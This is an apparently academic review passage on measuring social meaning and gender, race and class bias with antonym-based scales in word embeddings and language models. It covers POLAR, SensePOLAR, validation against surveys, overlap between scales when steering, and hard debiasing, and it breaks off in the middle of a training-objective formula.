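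In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the problem of describing a word with large, nearly cancelling amounts of different scales is worst when the scales and dimensions are about equal in number. A small set of scales seldom contains one that the others can almost reproduce. With many more scales than dimensions, each direction is covered by several scales, and the generalised inverse can spread a word's component in that direction across them. With nearly equal numbers, the scales barely cover some directions, so a word that extends in one of those directions can only be built by combining large amounts of scales that nearly cancel.

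Random scales give a rough idea of the size of this effect. For n random scales in d dimensions, the ratio between the most and the least amplified directions is approximately

(√n + √d) / |√n − √d|

For 1,468 scales in 300 dimensions, a common size for static embeddings, the ratio is about 2.7. For 330 scales it is about 42, and under this formula it grows without limit as n approaches 300. Antonym scales aren't random and overlap more, so the real ratios will be higher, but the pattern should be similar. Projections don't have this problem because they involve no inverse.

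### SensePOLAR: scales for word senses

POLAR gives each word one vector, including the words at the ends of the scales. "Right" can be the opposite of "left" or of "wrong", so POLAR puts "correct" far towards the "right" end of the left-right scale. *SensePOLAR* (Engler, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by applying the method to BERT and building scales from word senses instead of words, in five steps.

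1. To get a vector for a word, they give BERT a sentence that contains it and take the vector BERT computes for that word, which has 768 entries. BERT splits some words into pieces, and in that case they average the vectors of the pieces.
2. They take pairs of opposite senses from WordNet, a dictionary database that lists each sense of a word separately. WordNet has more than 6,000 such pairs, and they keep the 1,763 that have example sentences for both senses.
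3. For each sense, they run its example sentences through BERT and average the resulting vectors of the word. They say that a single suitable sentence is usually enough.
4. They subtract one sense vector from its opposite in each pair and stack the 1,763 differences in a matrix.
5. They convert a word's vector into coordinates on these scales with the generalised inverse, as in POLAR. When they interpret the scores, they also subtract the average coordinates of all the words in a corpus.

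The last subtraction, called centring, is necessary because BERT's vectors all point in roughly similar directions. Without it, much of a word's score on any scale would come from what all words have in common. With centring, zero is the position of the average word in the corpus, which may not be neutral. If the average word leans slightly female, a score towards "male" may only mean that a word leans less female than average.

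The published formula also doesn't scale the differences to length 1. Because there are more scales than dimensions, the smallest-squares rule tends to give longer differences larger coordinates. Engler and colleagues rank the scales by coordinate size, so a pair of senses whose vectors are far apart tends to rank higher, whatever the word.

To check that the scales separate senses, they placed "right" on them in three contexts. The table shows where three of the scales ranked among them all.

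| Scale | "He went to the right" | "His argument is right" | "Film rights" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right (direction) | 1st | 38th | 32nd |
| Wrong-right (correctness) | 44th | 1st | 291st |
| Wrong-right (lawfulness) | 55th | 27th | 9th |

The correct sense scores highest each time, but this is an easy test, because "right" is itself one end of all three scales. The black-white scales are a better illustration. Words such as "milk" and "coal" are neutral on the ethnicity scale but clearly separated on the colour scale. Celebrities' positions on the ethnicity scale mostly match their ethnicity.

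WordNet has five pairs of senses for wet and dry, which may split a word's score among them, as the duplicate gender scales did. Some of the example sentences for a sense contain a synonym instead of the word, and some belong to the opposite sense, such as "we docked at noon" for "undock". Engler and colleagues say the examples need manual checking. They also found that adding more scales did not always improve performance, and that there is no clear way to determine the best number.

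SensePOLAR vectors did nearly as well as the original ones in most standard language tasks. On the first version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, 86.85% of answers were exactly correct with SensePOLAR, compared with 86.92% with plain BERT. This shows that the conversion loses little, but not that the labels are right. As long as the 1,763 differences cover all 768 dimensions, multiplying each difference by its coordinate and adding the results gives back the original vector, even if the labels are shuffled.

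### Whether people agree with SensePOLAR

Testing the labels requires human judgments. Engler and colleagues picked 15 common words at random and showed each, in a short context, to three annotators recruited online. For each word, the annotators saw SensePOLAR's top five scales and five drawn at random from the lower half of its ranking, all in random order. Each annotator chose the five that described the word best, and the scales with the most votes became the standard for comparison.

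The table gives, for each k from 1 to 5, the probability that the annotators' five scales included all of SensePOLAR's k highest-ranked scales.

| SensePOLAR scales | Annotators' choice included all of them | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.876 | 0.5 |
| Top 2 | 0.558 | 0.22 |
| Top 3 | 0.312 | 0.083 |
| Top 4 | 0.187 | 0.023 |
| Top 5 | 0.093 | 0.004 |

The figure for the top two is about 65% in the paper's text but 0.558 in its table. Agreement is well above chance throughout, but the estimates are imprecise because a proportion of 0.876 among 15 words has a standard error of about 0.09.

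The annotators only had to tell SensePOLAR's best scales from ones it had ranked as poor, which is easier than finding the best among 1,763. In that task, they chose scales without choosing an end of each. Engler and colleagues also had them rate the word on each scale from 1 to 7, and report that the ratings were furthest from neutral on SensePOLAR's top scales. They do not report how often the annotators and SensePOLAR favoured the same end. Agreement on the end matters more for questions about bias, because knowing that male-female is a relevant scale for a word is not much use if the method might have the direction wrong.

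In another test, people saw a word's ten top scales, with its scores on them, and chose which of two meanings the word had. They were right about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Engler and colleagues had picked these examples by hand, so the figure describes favourable cases.

### "Physics", "doctor" and other readings of bias

In a single sentence on SensePOLAR's limitations, Engler and colleagues write that "physics" has a high rating towards "male" on the male-female scale, as an example of a bias that the method inherits from BERT. They give no score or rank, and don't say which sentence the word was in when it was rated. They also don't compare it with other subjects, so we can't tell whether "physics" leans further towards "male" than "chemistry" or "poetry" does. The rating is a coordinate after a change of basis, so the word's projection onto the same scale could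 be smaller or have the opposite sign. The claim is plausible given what other researchers found for science words in static embeddings, but it adds little to that evidence.

Engler and colleagues compare ethnic groups in two examples, using sentences based on StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes for testing language models. In one, BERT estimated how likely one sentence was to follow another. It gave "All people like that are criminals" a higher probability of following a sentence about Hispanic people than the same sentence about American people. The vectors for "Hispanic" and "American" differed most on scales mainly about legal status, with "Hispanic" closer to "undocumented" and "irregular", as well as to "unrighteous".

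The other comparison used the sentence "Because he is black, he works as a" followed by a blank, and the same sentence with "white". BERT's predictions for the blank were very different in the two sentences. The vectors it computed for the blank differed most on the scale from employed to unemployed, with the vector from the "black" sentence closer to "unemployed".

These are single examples, and in each the researchers searched 1,763 scales for the largest difference. Some scale will always rank first, and among so many there is a good chance of finding one that fits a known stereotype. A fairer test would fix the scale in advance, or repeat the search with many sentences and with groups that have no such stereotype. Still, the examples illustrate how the method might be used. A change in BERT's confidence shows that the model treats two words differently, and the scales suggest what the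 difference might be about.

SensePOLAR also places "doctor" far towards "guilty" on the scale from innocent to guilty. Engler and colleagues list this rating as counter-intuitive because it doesn't match how people usually see doctors. They suggest that there are probably more stories about guilty doctors than innocent ones, since an innocent doctor is less interesting, which would be reporting bias. They did not count such stories, though, and the rating could also come from a poor example sentence for "guilty" or "innocent", or from an overlapping scale that pushed the coordinate too far, as hard-soft did in the invented example.

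The two ratings come from the same calculation, and the scores alone give no basis for treating them differently. Engler and colleagues call the rating of "physics" a bias of the model because it matches a stereotype, and the rating of "doctor" an oddity because it does not. They suggest that SensePOLAR, combined with existing methods for reducing bias in BERT, could help reveal biases and perhaps remove them. Each rating would first need to be checked against projections, control words and the sentences in which the word occurs.

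### Contextualised axes for describing people

Lucy and colleagues also built scales from BERT's vectors and WordNet's antonyms, but they used the same simpler calculation as An and colleagues. They took the cosine between a word and each scale separately, so a word's score on one scale doesn't depend on the other scales. Each end of a scale combines several similar adjectives. Their GloVe baseline started with 723 scales, with an average of nearly ten adjectives at each end.

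Lucy and colleagues were mainly concerned that opposites often have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences. In "she wore a beautiful dress", "ugly" would fit just as well, so the sentence does little to distinguish the two words. To find sentences that distinguish opposites better, they collected up to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each adjective, hid the adjective and had BERT predict the missing word. They discarded sentences in which BERT gave the antonyms a higher probability than the synonyms, and used the 100 in which the synonyms had the highest probability. They also tried standardising the vectors by subtracting the average of each entry and dividing by its standard deviation.

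To test a scale, they left out one adjective at a time, rebuilt the scale from the others and checked whether the left-out adjective fell on the correct side. They counted a scale as consistent if the average position of the left-out adjectives from each end was not on the wrong side.

| How the scales were built | Average score | Consistent scales |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
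| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, random sentences, standardised | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, selected sentences, standardised | 0.133 | 512 |

Selecting sentences added 43 or 44 consistent scales, while standardising, which takes less computation, added 75 or 76. Even the best method produced only nine more consistent scales than GloVe. Every method had trouble with the east-west scale, perhaps because text alone contains little information about directions. The BERT versions also had trouble separating "lower-class" from "upper-class", which is a reason to test a social class scale before using it to measure bias.

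Lucy and colleagues then placed 300 occupations on the consistent scales, using sentences from the occupations' Wikipedia pages. For sports, the best description was "spry, gymnastic, sporty", and for mathematics and statistics it was "enumerable, estimable, calculable". Three students ranked the descriptions from the five methods, and the selected and standardised version had the best average rank, 1.97, compared with 3.49 for GloVe.

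For health occupations, however, the top description was "unhealthy, pathologic, asthmatic". Lucy and colleagues explain that doctors work around a lot of illness, and that closeness between vectors can reflect any kind of association, not only a person's traits. They call such distances a "foggy window". The same caution applies to "doctor" and "guilty", and to "physics" and "male".

To find out what the sentences contribute without the occupation's name, Lucy and colleagues replaced every occupation with "person". At first the top scales were much the same for all the groups, because the word "person" had more influence than the sentence around it, as occupation words did in Klein and colleagues' Dutch model. They therefore looked at how far "person" shifted from its usual position in each group of sentences. Some shifts made sense, such as the one towards "calculable" for mathematicians,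 but others did not, such as the one towards "boneless, deboned, boned" in sentences about agriculture.

With more text, the replacement method gave clearer results. Lucy and colleagues applied it to about two billion words and word pieces, from 2005 to 2019, from online men's communities with extreme views on women and relationships. They replaced words for women with "person" or "people" so that insults in the words themselves would not affect the score. They then compared the contexts with those on mainstream relationship forums. The extreme communities' contexts were closer to "detestable", "sickening" and "dirty". The difference was especially large from late 2017 to mid-2019, when the incel movement was at its height.

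Lucy and colleagues note that if contexts for women are closer to "unpleasant", the text may describe unpleasant things that happen to women, the writers may think women are unpleasant, or both. Because each occurrence has its own score, a researcher can read the sentences at the two ends of a scale to find out which. On the scale from lovable to detestable, the sentences furthest towards "detestable" included one that called women evil and another that called them parasites.

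The labels also need to be checked for prejudice. WordNet lists "gross" and "fat" as similar words, so a scale built from its groups of adjectives can contain a prejudice before anyone places a word on it.

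## How well the scales agree with people's judgements and with the world

A scale may not measure what its label names. For example, a researcher might subtract the vector for "poor" from the vector for "rich" and call the result a class scale, but a word's position on it could depend on something else, such as how formal the word is. Researchers usually check a scale by comparing the positions of many words with evidence from outside the text. Some have used surveys in which people rate the same words, and others have used statistics such as the share of women in each occupation. The surveys and statistics can disagree, because people's image of an occupation may not match who works in it.

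### Employment and stereotypes

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared embedding scores with both people's judgements and real-world data. They averaged the vectors for a list of male words and, separately, for a list of female words. An occupation's score is its distance from the male average minus its distance from the female average, so a positive score means the occupation is closer to the female average. In the Google News embedding, women's share of each occupation in the United States in 2015 accounted for 46% of the variation in the scores, a correlation of about 0.68. Occupations with roughly equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero.

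Stereotypes partly follow employment, so this result doesn't show which of the two the scores match more closely. To compare them, Garg and colleagues added crowd ratings of occupational stereotypes that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. Among the occupations with both kinds of data, the stereotype ratings alone accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores, and the actual share of women alone accounted for 41%. When both went into one regression, the ratings remained highly significant (p < 0.00001), but the share of women added no detectable information (p > 0.2).

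When people rated an occupation as more female than its employment figures would predict, the embedding also tended to place it further towards women than those figures would predict. The two sets of departures from the employment prediction had a correlation of 0.65.

This is good evidence that the scores contain stereotypes that employment can't explain, but it doesn't show that employment has no influence. The real workforce presumably shapes both what people think of an occupation and what journalists write about it. This regression can't rule out that employment affects the scores through people's beliefs.

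For earlier periods, Garg and colleagues used embeddings trained on American texts from each decade of the twentieth century. The scores correlated with women's share of occupations in every decade from 1910 to 1990, and the relationship hardly changed. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce that was about 12% female in any decade. Without this stability, a change in scores over time might only reflect a change in how the scores relate to employment. The average score moved towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of the occupations rose. Any two quantities that rise over the same few decades will look related, so the correlations within each decade are stronger evidence than the matching trends.

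The scores also correlated with ratings of 230 adjectives that psychologists collected in 1977 and again in 1990. In 1910 the adjectives closest to women included "charming", "placid" and "delicate". In 1990 they included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional", but also "morbid" and "artificial", which are harder to explain.

For ethnicity, the seed words were surnames. The scores significantly predicted the share of Hispanic workers in an occupation (p < 0.00001), but the evidence was weaker for Asian workers (p < 0.05). The occupation closest to white surnames was "smith", which is also a common surname, so Garg and colleagues left it out of the regressions.

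### Gender, class and race in surveys

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items from 0 to 100 on three scales: feminine to masculine, working class to upper class, and white to African American. The items were foods, clothes, vehicles, sports, music genres, occupations and first names. They built the matching scales in four embeddings by averaging the differences between the words in several pairs, such as man-woman, rich-poor and black-white. The table shows the correlation between the survey ratings and the items' projections onto these scales.

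| Training text | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Google News | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Web pages | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Books, 2000–2012 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

The correlations for class were between 0.40 and 0.60. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans point out that their respondents disagreed more about class and race than about gender, and that pairs such as rich-poor may define class less sharply than man-woman defines gender. The book corpus was also all in lower case, which left only four usable word pairs for race instead of six.

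The gender correlations are high partly because the researchers picked items that they expected to differ widely, including first names, many of which indicate gender directly. The results for narrower groups of items are more uneven. Within each group, the researchers took all the pairs with a clear difference in the survey and checked whether the Google News embedding put them in the same order. In most groups it did so for more than 80% of pairs. On race, it ordered every pair of first names correctly but only 51.8% of the pairs of clothing items, which is barely better than guessing. Respondents had given the clothes similar ratings on race, so the scale had little difference to detect.

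An embedding can agree with a survey and still be inaccurate about the world. Both the respondents and the embedding placed techno music towards the white end of the race scale, although music historians trace it partly to African American artists in Detroit in the 1980s.

Grand and colleagues (2022) found similar scales for properties of physical objects, such as size, speed and danger, according to Erk and Apidianaki's *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space* (2024). People can check these properties against the objects themselves, whereas the standard for traits such as class is other people's opinion.

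### Which beliefs about people the scales recover

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, focused on words for kinds of people, such as "judge", "toddler" and "thug". In their survey, 247 respondents rated 57 such words on 17 scales, covering age, gender, five ethnic groups, seven institutions such as medicine and the family, and the three factors from Osgood's work (good or bad, strong or weak, active or passive). Joseph and Morgan compared these ratings and three older sets with positions in twelve public embeddings, using several lists of seed words and several formulas.

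Across all these combinations, the average correlation was only 0.32. This average includes some poor choices, such as embeddings with 50 dimensions, and the choice of embedding alone could lower a correlation by as much as 0.35. The formula made little difference, and the trait made the most. The scales for gender, medicine and the family matched the survey best, while those for age and for most ethnic groups, including white and Latino, matched it worst.

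Joseph and Morgan found that the scales worked best for traits on which the survey ratings of different words were furthest apart. This spread had a correlation of 0.91 with how accurate the scales were. A simple model shows why it matters so much. Suppose the survey ratings are exact and each word's position equals its true value plus a random error. The correlation between ratings and positions is then

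r = S / √(S² + E²)

where S is the standard deviation of the true values and E is that of the errors. If S is twice as large as E, the correlation is 0.89. If S is half as large as E, it is 0.45. An embedding with the same amount of error on every scale could therefore look accurate on gender and inaccurate on race merely because the words in the test differ more in gender. Joseph and Morgan warn that a list of heavily racialised but ungendered words might well reverse the two results.

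Joseph and Morgan also tested individual beliefs. For each word, they took the other words that the survey clearly placed above or below it on a scale and counted how many the embedding placed on the same side. With the best method for each scale, the average was 74.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. For words at the extremes of a scale, it was nearly 100%. Respondents estimated that 47% of criminals and 42% of thugs were Black. The embedding ranked both words perfectly on that scale but did badly on "liberal". They conclude that embeddings are a reliable guide only to the most extreme and widely shared beliefs. A word may be near the middle of a scale because people see it as neutral or because the measurement failed.

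### Gender gaps across countries

If language reflects social conditions, embeddings trained on text from different places should differ in ways that match local statistics. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues tested this in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2019), using 2018 tweets from 99 countries and 51 US regions (the states and Washington, DC). They trained a separate embedding for each place, projected themed groups of words onto a male-female line, and compared the groups' average positions with official statistics on gender gaps.

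Words about government leaned further towards women in countries where women had more political power, and this lean accounted for 28% of the variation in an index of political empowerment. In the United States, the strongest result was for words such as "dangerous" and "toxic". The more these words leaned towards women in a region's tweets, the less women there earned relative to men, and the lean accounted for 51% of the variation in the pay gap. Women earned from 69.9 cents in Utah to 91.2 cents in Vermont for each dollar men earned.

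The result for politics has a plausible direct explanation, since people who tweet about a female minister will write "she" near "minister". The result for threat words is harder to interpret. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men in some cultures react to threats to their masculinity by asserting dominance, but nothing in the data tests this idea.

In a control version of the international analysis, none of four random groups of words accounted for more than 9% of the variation in any statistic. The strongest results are therefore unlikely to be accidents, but their size is less certain. The international analysis alone compared nine themed groups or words with 18 statistics, which gives 162 chances of a striking result. For each comparison, a program also used a fifth of the places to choose the most predictive words in the group, and the final calculation included those same places.

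The training method also affects the results. In one comparison, where the words were chosen using all the regions, the threat words accounted for 61% of the variation in the pay gap with skip-gram but only 30% with GloVe. Friedman and colleagues used skip-gram for their main results because it gave the strongest correlations. They also used only tweets in English, so in many countries the text came from an unrepresentative minority.

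### Large language models

A large language model's input layer has a fixed vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), which later layers change depending on the surrounding text. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, compared the fixed input vectors of Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters against a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. The researchers left out words that the models split into pieces, and scales that were nearly duplicates, had too few suitable antonyms or produced very scattered ratings. This left 301 words and 28 scales, such as kind-cruel and foolish-wise, each built from ten pairs of antonyms. Across the scales, the correlations between people's ratings and the words' positions on the scales ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

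Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, studied the middle layers, where researchers most often try to monitor or change a model's behaviour. They gave Llama 3 models with 3 and 70 billion parameters prompts such as a request to define a word, and averaged the vectors that each model computed while processing them. With 360 words and 32 scales from the same survey, the correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to above 0.8 and were slightly higher in the smaller model.

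The best scales in the middle layers did better than the best in the input layer, but the two studies used different models, words and scales, so the layer may not be the reason. Both papers plot a result for each scale but discuss only the range, without singling out a masculine-feminine scale. A good match on beautiful-ugly doesn't guarantee one on gender, so the range alone is weak evidence of how well these models reproduce people's gender associations. Still, a test with hundreds of words and independent ratings is much stronger evidence than SensePOLAR's 15-word test that labels can be meaningful.

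### How the choice of seed words changes a scale

Many disagreements between scales and surveys could come from the words at the ends of a scale. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 widely cited papers and found problems that readers could not see from the results. One set for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether women are associated with domestic work would partly compare female words with each other. A set for ugliness contained "fat" and "wrinkled", which builds a prejudice about weight and age into the measure.

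Some pairs of word sets barely distinguish the two ends of a scale. Two lists of surnames, meant to represent Black and white Americans, both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". To measure how well two sets mark opposite ends, Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the scale and took the difference between the sets' average ranks, adjusted to run from 0 to 1. The surname lists scored 0.05, while lists of male and female family words scored 0.909.

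They also imagined a researcher who wants to know whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies do. They took six sets of female seed words from earlier papers and measured how close each set was to unpleasant words. Some sets showed no significant difference between the genres, while others showed a much larger difference, so the researcher's conclusion would depend on which set they chose. One of the six sets consisted of occupations stereotyped as female, such as "nanny" and "socialite", which measures something different from "she" and "her".

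The way a researcher pairs the seed words can also affect the scale. With the usual gender pairs, such as she-he and woman-man, principal component analysis finds a single dominant direction. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, no direction dominated, and the words at the two ends were less clearly male and female. But with social class words, shuffled pairs gave a direction that accounted for more of the variation than the direction from sensible pairs such as richest-poorest. A dominant direction therefore doesn't prove that a scale measures what its label describes.

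Scales that simply average the differences don't have this problem, because the order of the words drops out of the sum:

(she − he) + (woman − man) = (she − man) + (woman − he)

This holds as long as nobody scales each difference to length 1 before averaging, as Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline did.

Joseph and Morgan found that the choice of seed words usually had little effect, but it mattered for the gender scale. When they built that scale from the survey's labels for its ends, "always male" and "always female", its correlation with the ratings was about 0.5 lower than that of a scale built from words such as "he" and "she". Phrases such as "male nurse" may have distorted the scale built from the labels.

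The two papers' conclusions differ partly because they studied different cases. Joseph and Morgan looked at correlations across dozens of words in large public embeddings, where many errors cancel out. Antoniak and Mimno focused mainly on small collections, such as one of 8,888 newspaper articles, and on single comparisons, where one unsuitable seed word can change the result. However, they report similar variation in the Google News embedding, so a large corpus does not fully prevent it.

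One remedy is to combine the direction given by the seed words with people's ratings of where some words fall on the scale. Erk and Apidianaki did this, hoping to reduce the noise in both. They tested the adjusted scales on object properties such as size and danger, and on how formal or complex a phrase is. The adjusted scales predicted ratings markedly better than scales built from seed words alone, especially where the latter had worked badly.

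But a scale fitted to human ratings is no longer independent evidence of what is in the text. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans considered weighting their word pairs to match their survey but decided against it, because they couldn't survey people from the 1920s and weights based on a present-day survey might not suit older texts.

Others have proposed statistical checks that need no ratings. *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2026) offers a measure of how reliable a list of seed words is. *Anchoring race* provides measures for race scales. It notes that researchers often choose the words for these scales by intuition, and that race lacks gender's clear opposites. These checks can expose an unstable list, but a stable list may still measure the wrong thing.

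### Groups that writers treat as the default

Reporting bias can also make a scale lopsided. In a society where most people in the news are white, writers may mention that someone is Black more often than that someone is white. The words for white people may then have little distinctive context, which would leave their average vector close to the average of the whole vocabulary.

In an invented example, let the vocabulary's average be at (0, 0), the default group at (0.1, 0) and the other group at (0, 0.8). The scale is the difference between the groups, (−0.1, 0.8). A word at (1, 0) points exactly towards the default group, and a word at (0, 1) points exactly towards the other group. Their dot products with the scale are:

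default group's word: 1 × (−0.1) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.1

other group's word: 0 × (−0.1) + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

Both words have a cosine of 1 with their own group, yet the scale makes one look almost neutral and the other strongly associated. In effect, it measures only how closely a word relates to the group that writers mention. A researcher might therefore conclude that hardly any words have a white association, even though the scale could not have detected such an association.

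Scaling both groups' vectors to length 1 before subtracting would fix this example, giving scores of −1 and 1. It would work less well in practice if the default group's vector is short because it is mostly noise, which scaling would enlarge. It is safer to report a word's similarity to each group as well as the difference.

The poor results for the white scale in Joseph and Morgan's survey fit this explanation. But the Latino scale did no better, and Latinos are not the default group in American news, so other problems must contribute.

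### Overlapping scales

A scale that measures its own trait well can still partly measure another trait if the two traits' scales are not at right angles. In the input layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline found that many pairs of their 28 scales had a cosine below 0.05, but many others had one between 0.1 and 0.3. A space with more than a thousand dimensions has room for all 28 to be at right angles to one another, so lack of space doesn't explain the overlap.

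Principal component analysis shows how much the scales vary together. If 28 scales were unrelated, any three components would account for about 11% of the variation. In the Gemma models, the first three accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the words' positions. The first component clearly separated good from bad. The second ran from bland to colourful, whereas the corresponding component in the human ratings ran from weak to strong. The third roughly separated active from passive.

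Such a figure depends partly on which words are chosen. If most of the kind things in a list are also soft, positions on kind-cruel and soft-hard will be correlated even if the two scales are at right angles. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore also analysed the 32 scales without projecting words onto them. Three components still accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% for scales at right angles.

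This does not mean that three numbers can describe what a word means, because the surveys use scales that people already treat as related, such as good-bad and beautiful-ugly. When Osgood and his colleagues chose scales with unrelated meanings, the three factors accounted for a relatively small part of the variation, according to the published version of Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans's study of culture. In the Google News embedding, the most important direction accounts for only 3.65% of the variation across the vocabulary, and gender accounts for 0.57%.

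Overlap matters most to people who try to change a model by moving its vectors, a technique called steering. Let f and g be two scales of length 1, and let w be a word's vector. Moving w along f by a fraction α of its own length changes its projection on g by

α × length of w × cos(f, g)

Kozlowski and Boutyline used α = 0.33. At that value, the word's vector moves along g by about a tenth of its length if the cosine is 0.3, and by less than a fiftieth if the cosine is 0.05.

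The formula describes only the vector, and later layers could cancel the change. To test this, both studies asked models whether they associated a word more with one adjective or its opposite, before and after moving the word along a different scale. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, might make a model more likely to call it kind. In both studies, these side effects were larger when the cosine between the two scales was higher. In the smallest Gemma model, the probability of choosing one adjective over the other shifted by an average of about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned scales.

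Steering had much weaker side effects in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than in the smaller one. But its intended effects were also weaker, so Kozlowski and Boutyline attribute the difference to the larger model being harder to steer in general, rather than to its scales being more independent.

### Whether the overlap is an error

Many researchers have treated side effects of this kind as accidents that occur because a model must fit many features into a limited space. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline argue that the overlap between scales reflects associations that people have. In their survey, people's ratings on two scales tended to be more strongly correlated when those scales had a higher cosine in the 12-billion-parameter model. The correlation between the two measures was 0.76.

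They also tested the effect of reducing the overlap through whitening, which other researchers had proposed as a way to limit side effects. Whitening stretches and shrinks the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. Afterwards, the average correlation between the words' positions and people's ratings fell by about 20%. This suggests that the overlap isn't only noise, because removing noise should have left the agreement unchanged or improved it.

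The experiment supports their argument but doesn't isolate the effect of the overlap. Whitening changes the whole space, including directions unrelated to the 28 scales, and it enlarges directions in which words barely differ. Those directions may contain mostly noise, which could account for some of the lost agreement. A narrower test would separate only the scales from one another and leave the rest of the space unchanged.

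Even if all of the 20% comes from real human associations, some of those associations may be stereotypes. If people think of soft things as feminine, a model that reproduces this link will agree better with a survey, but steering a word towards "soft" may also make it more feminine. The same kind of overlap affected measurement in the worked example for POLAR, where a word leaned male by projection only because it was hard. A researcher studying what people associate with a word may want to keep the overlap, but an engineer who wants to change one trait without affecting gender has to measure the angle between the two scales and correct for it.

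## Removing the gender direction from word vectors, and what remains

The most direct way to correct a word's position on the male-female line is to delete the part of its vector that lies along that line. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this method, called hard debiasing, in the same paper that introduced the gender direction. It makes "nurse" exactly neutral between "she" and "he". However, it hardly changes how close "nurse" is to "receptionist", and a program can use such similarities to identify which words originally leaned female.

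### Neutralising and equalising

Hard debiasing starts from the gender direction g, a vector of length 1 that principal component analysis extracts from ten word pairs. The first operation, neutralising, subtracts the gender component from every word that ought to be neutral and scales the result back to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / length of (w − (w · g) g)

In an invented space with three coordinates, for old age, childcare and gender (positive is female), the gender direction g is (0, 0, 1). "Babysit" is at (0, 0.80, 0.60), "grandmother" at (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) and "grandfather" at (0.80, 0.36, −0.48). Subtracting the gender component of "babysit" leaves (0, 0.80, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) when scaled to unit length.

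"Babysit" is still closer to "grandmother", because the two grandparents also differ in the childcare coordinate. The second operation, equalising, removes such differences from chosen pairs. It averages the two vectors, drops the gender component of the average to get a shared vector ν, and places the two words at equal distances on either side of it:

new w = ν ± √(1 − |ν|²) × g

The average of the two grandparents is (0.64, 0.50, 0.06), so ν is (0.64, 0.50, 0). "Grandmother" moves to (0.64, 0.50, 0.58) and "grandfather" to (0.64, 0.50, −0.58).

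| Cosine with "babysit" | Grandmother | Grandfather |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| After neutralising | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| After equalising | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The pair keeps its gender difference, so "she is to grandmother as he is to grandfather" still works. Equalising places the two words on either side of their midpoint because zero on the gender direction isn't always between them. In the Google News embedding, "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of zero, so equalising them without using the midpoint would give them the same vector.

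### Soft debiasing

Equalising also removes differences that have nothing to do with gender. English speakers can "grandfather a regulation" (exempt existing cases from it) but can't "grandmother" one, and a language model should know this. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a gentler alternative, soft debiasing, which looks for one linear transformation T of the whole space that minimises

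‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

The columns of W are the vectors for all the words, the columns of N are the vectors for the neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared entries. The first term grows when the dot products between words change, and the second grows when neutral words overlap with the gender direction. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising, and Bolukbasi and colleagues used 0.2.

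They tested both methods on the Google News embedding by generating she-he analogies again and having crowd workers judge the best 150. A majority of workers called 19% of the analogies stereotypical before debiasing and 6% after hard debiasing, which left about as many appropriate analogies as before. The word paired with "doctor" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes. Neither method changed the scores on two word similarity tests and an analogy test by more than 0.4 points out of 100.

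### Choosing the words to neutralise

These results depend on a list of words to leave alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a linear classifier on them to expand the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million entries.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that this longer list contained "wolf cub" and "au lait" but not "godfather". They also checked how debiasing affected the original analogies, whereas the crowd workers had judged newly generated ones. Among analogies with a strong gender contrast, hard debiasing with this list preserved 80.0% of the stereotypical ones and only 16.5% of the appropriate ones, although it is meant to remove the former and keep the latter.

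The problem was the word list, because the same projection did much better with another rule for choosing which words to neutralise. Ethayarajh and colleagues built a second direction from stereotyped pairs such as doctor-midwife, and neutralised a word only if it extended further along that direction than along the ordinary gender direction. This preserved 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotypical ones. The rule may have had an advantage in this test because it was built from stereotypical analogies.

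### GN-GloVe: one coordinate for gender

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, avoid a separate classifier by dealing with gender during training. Their method, GN-GloVe, reserves the last coordinate of each vector for gender and tries to keep gender out of the others. A user can then keep the last coordinate or drop it, depending on the application. The training objective has three parts:

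J = J_G + 0.8 × J_D + 0.8 × J_E

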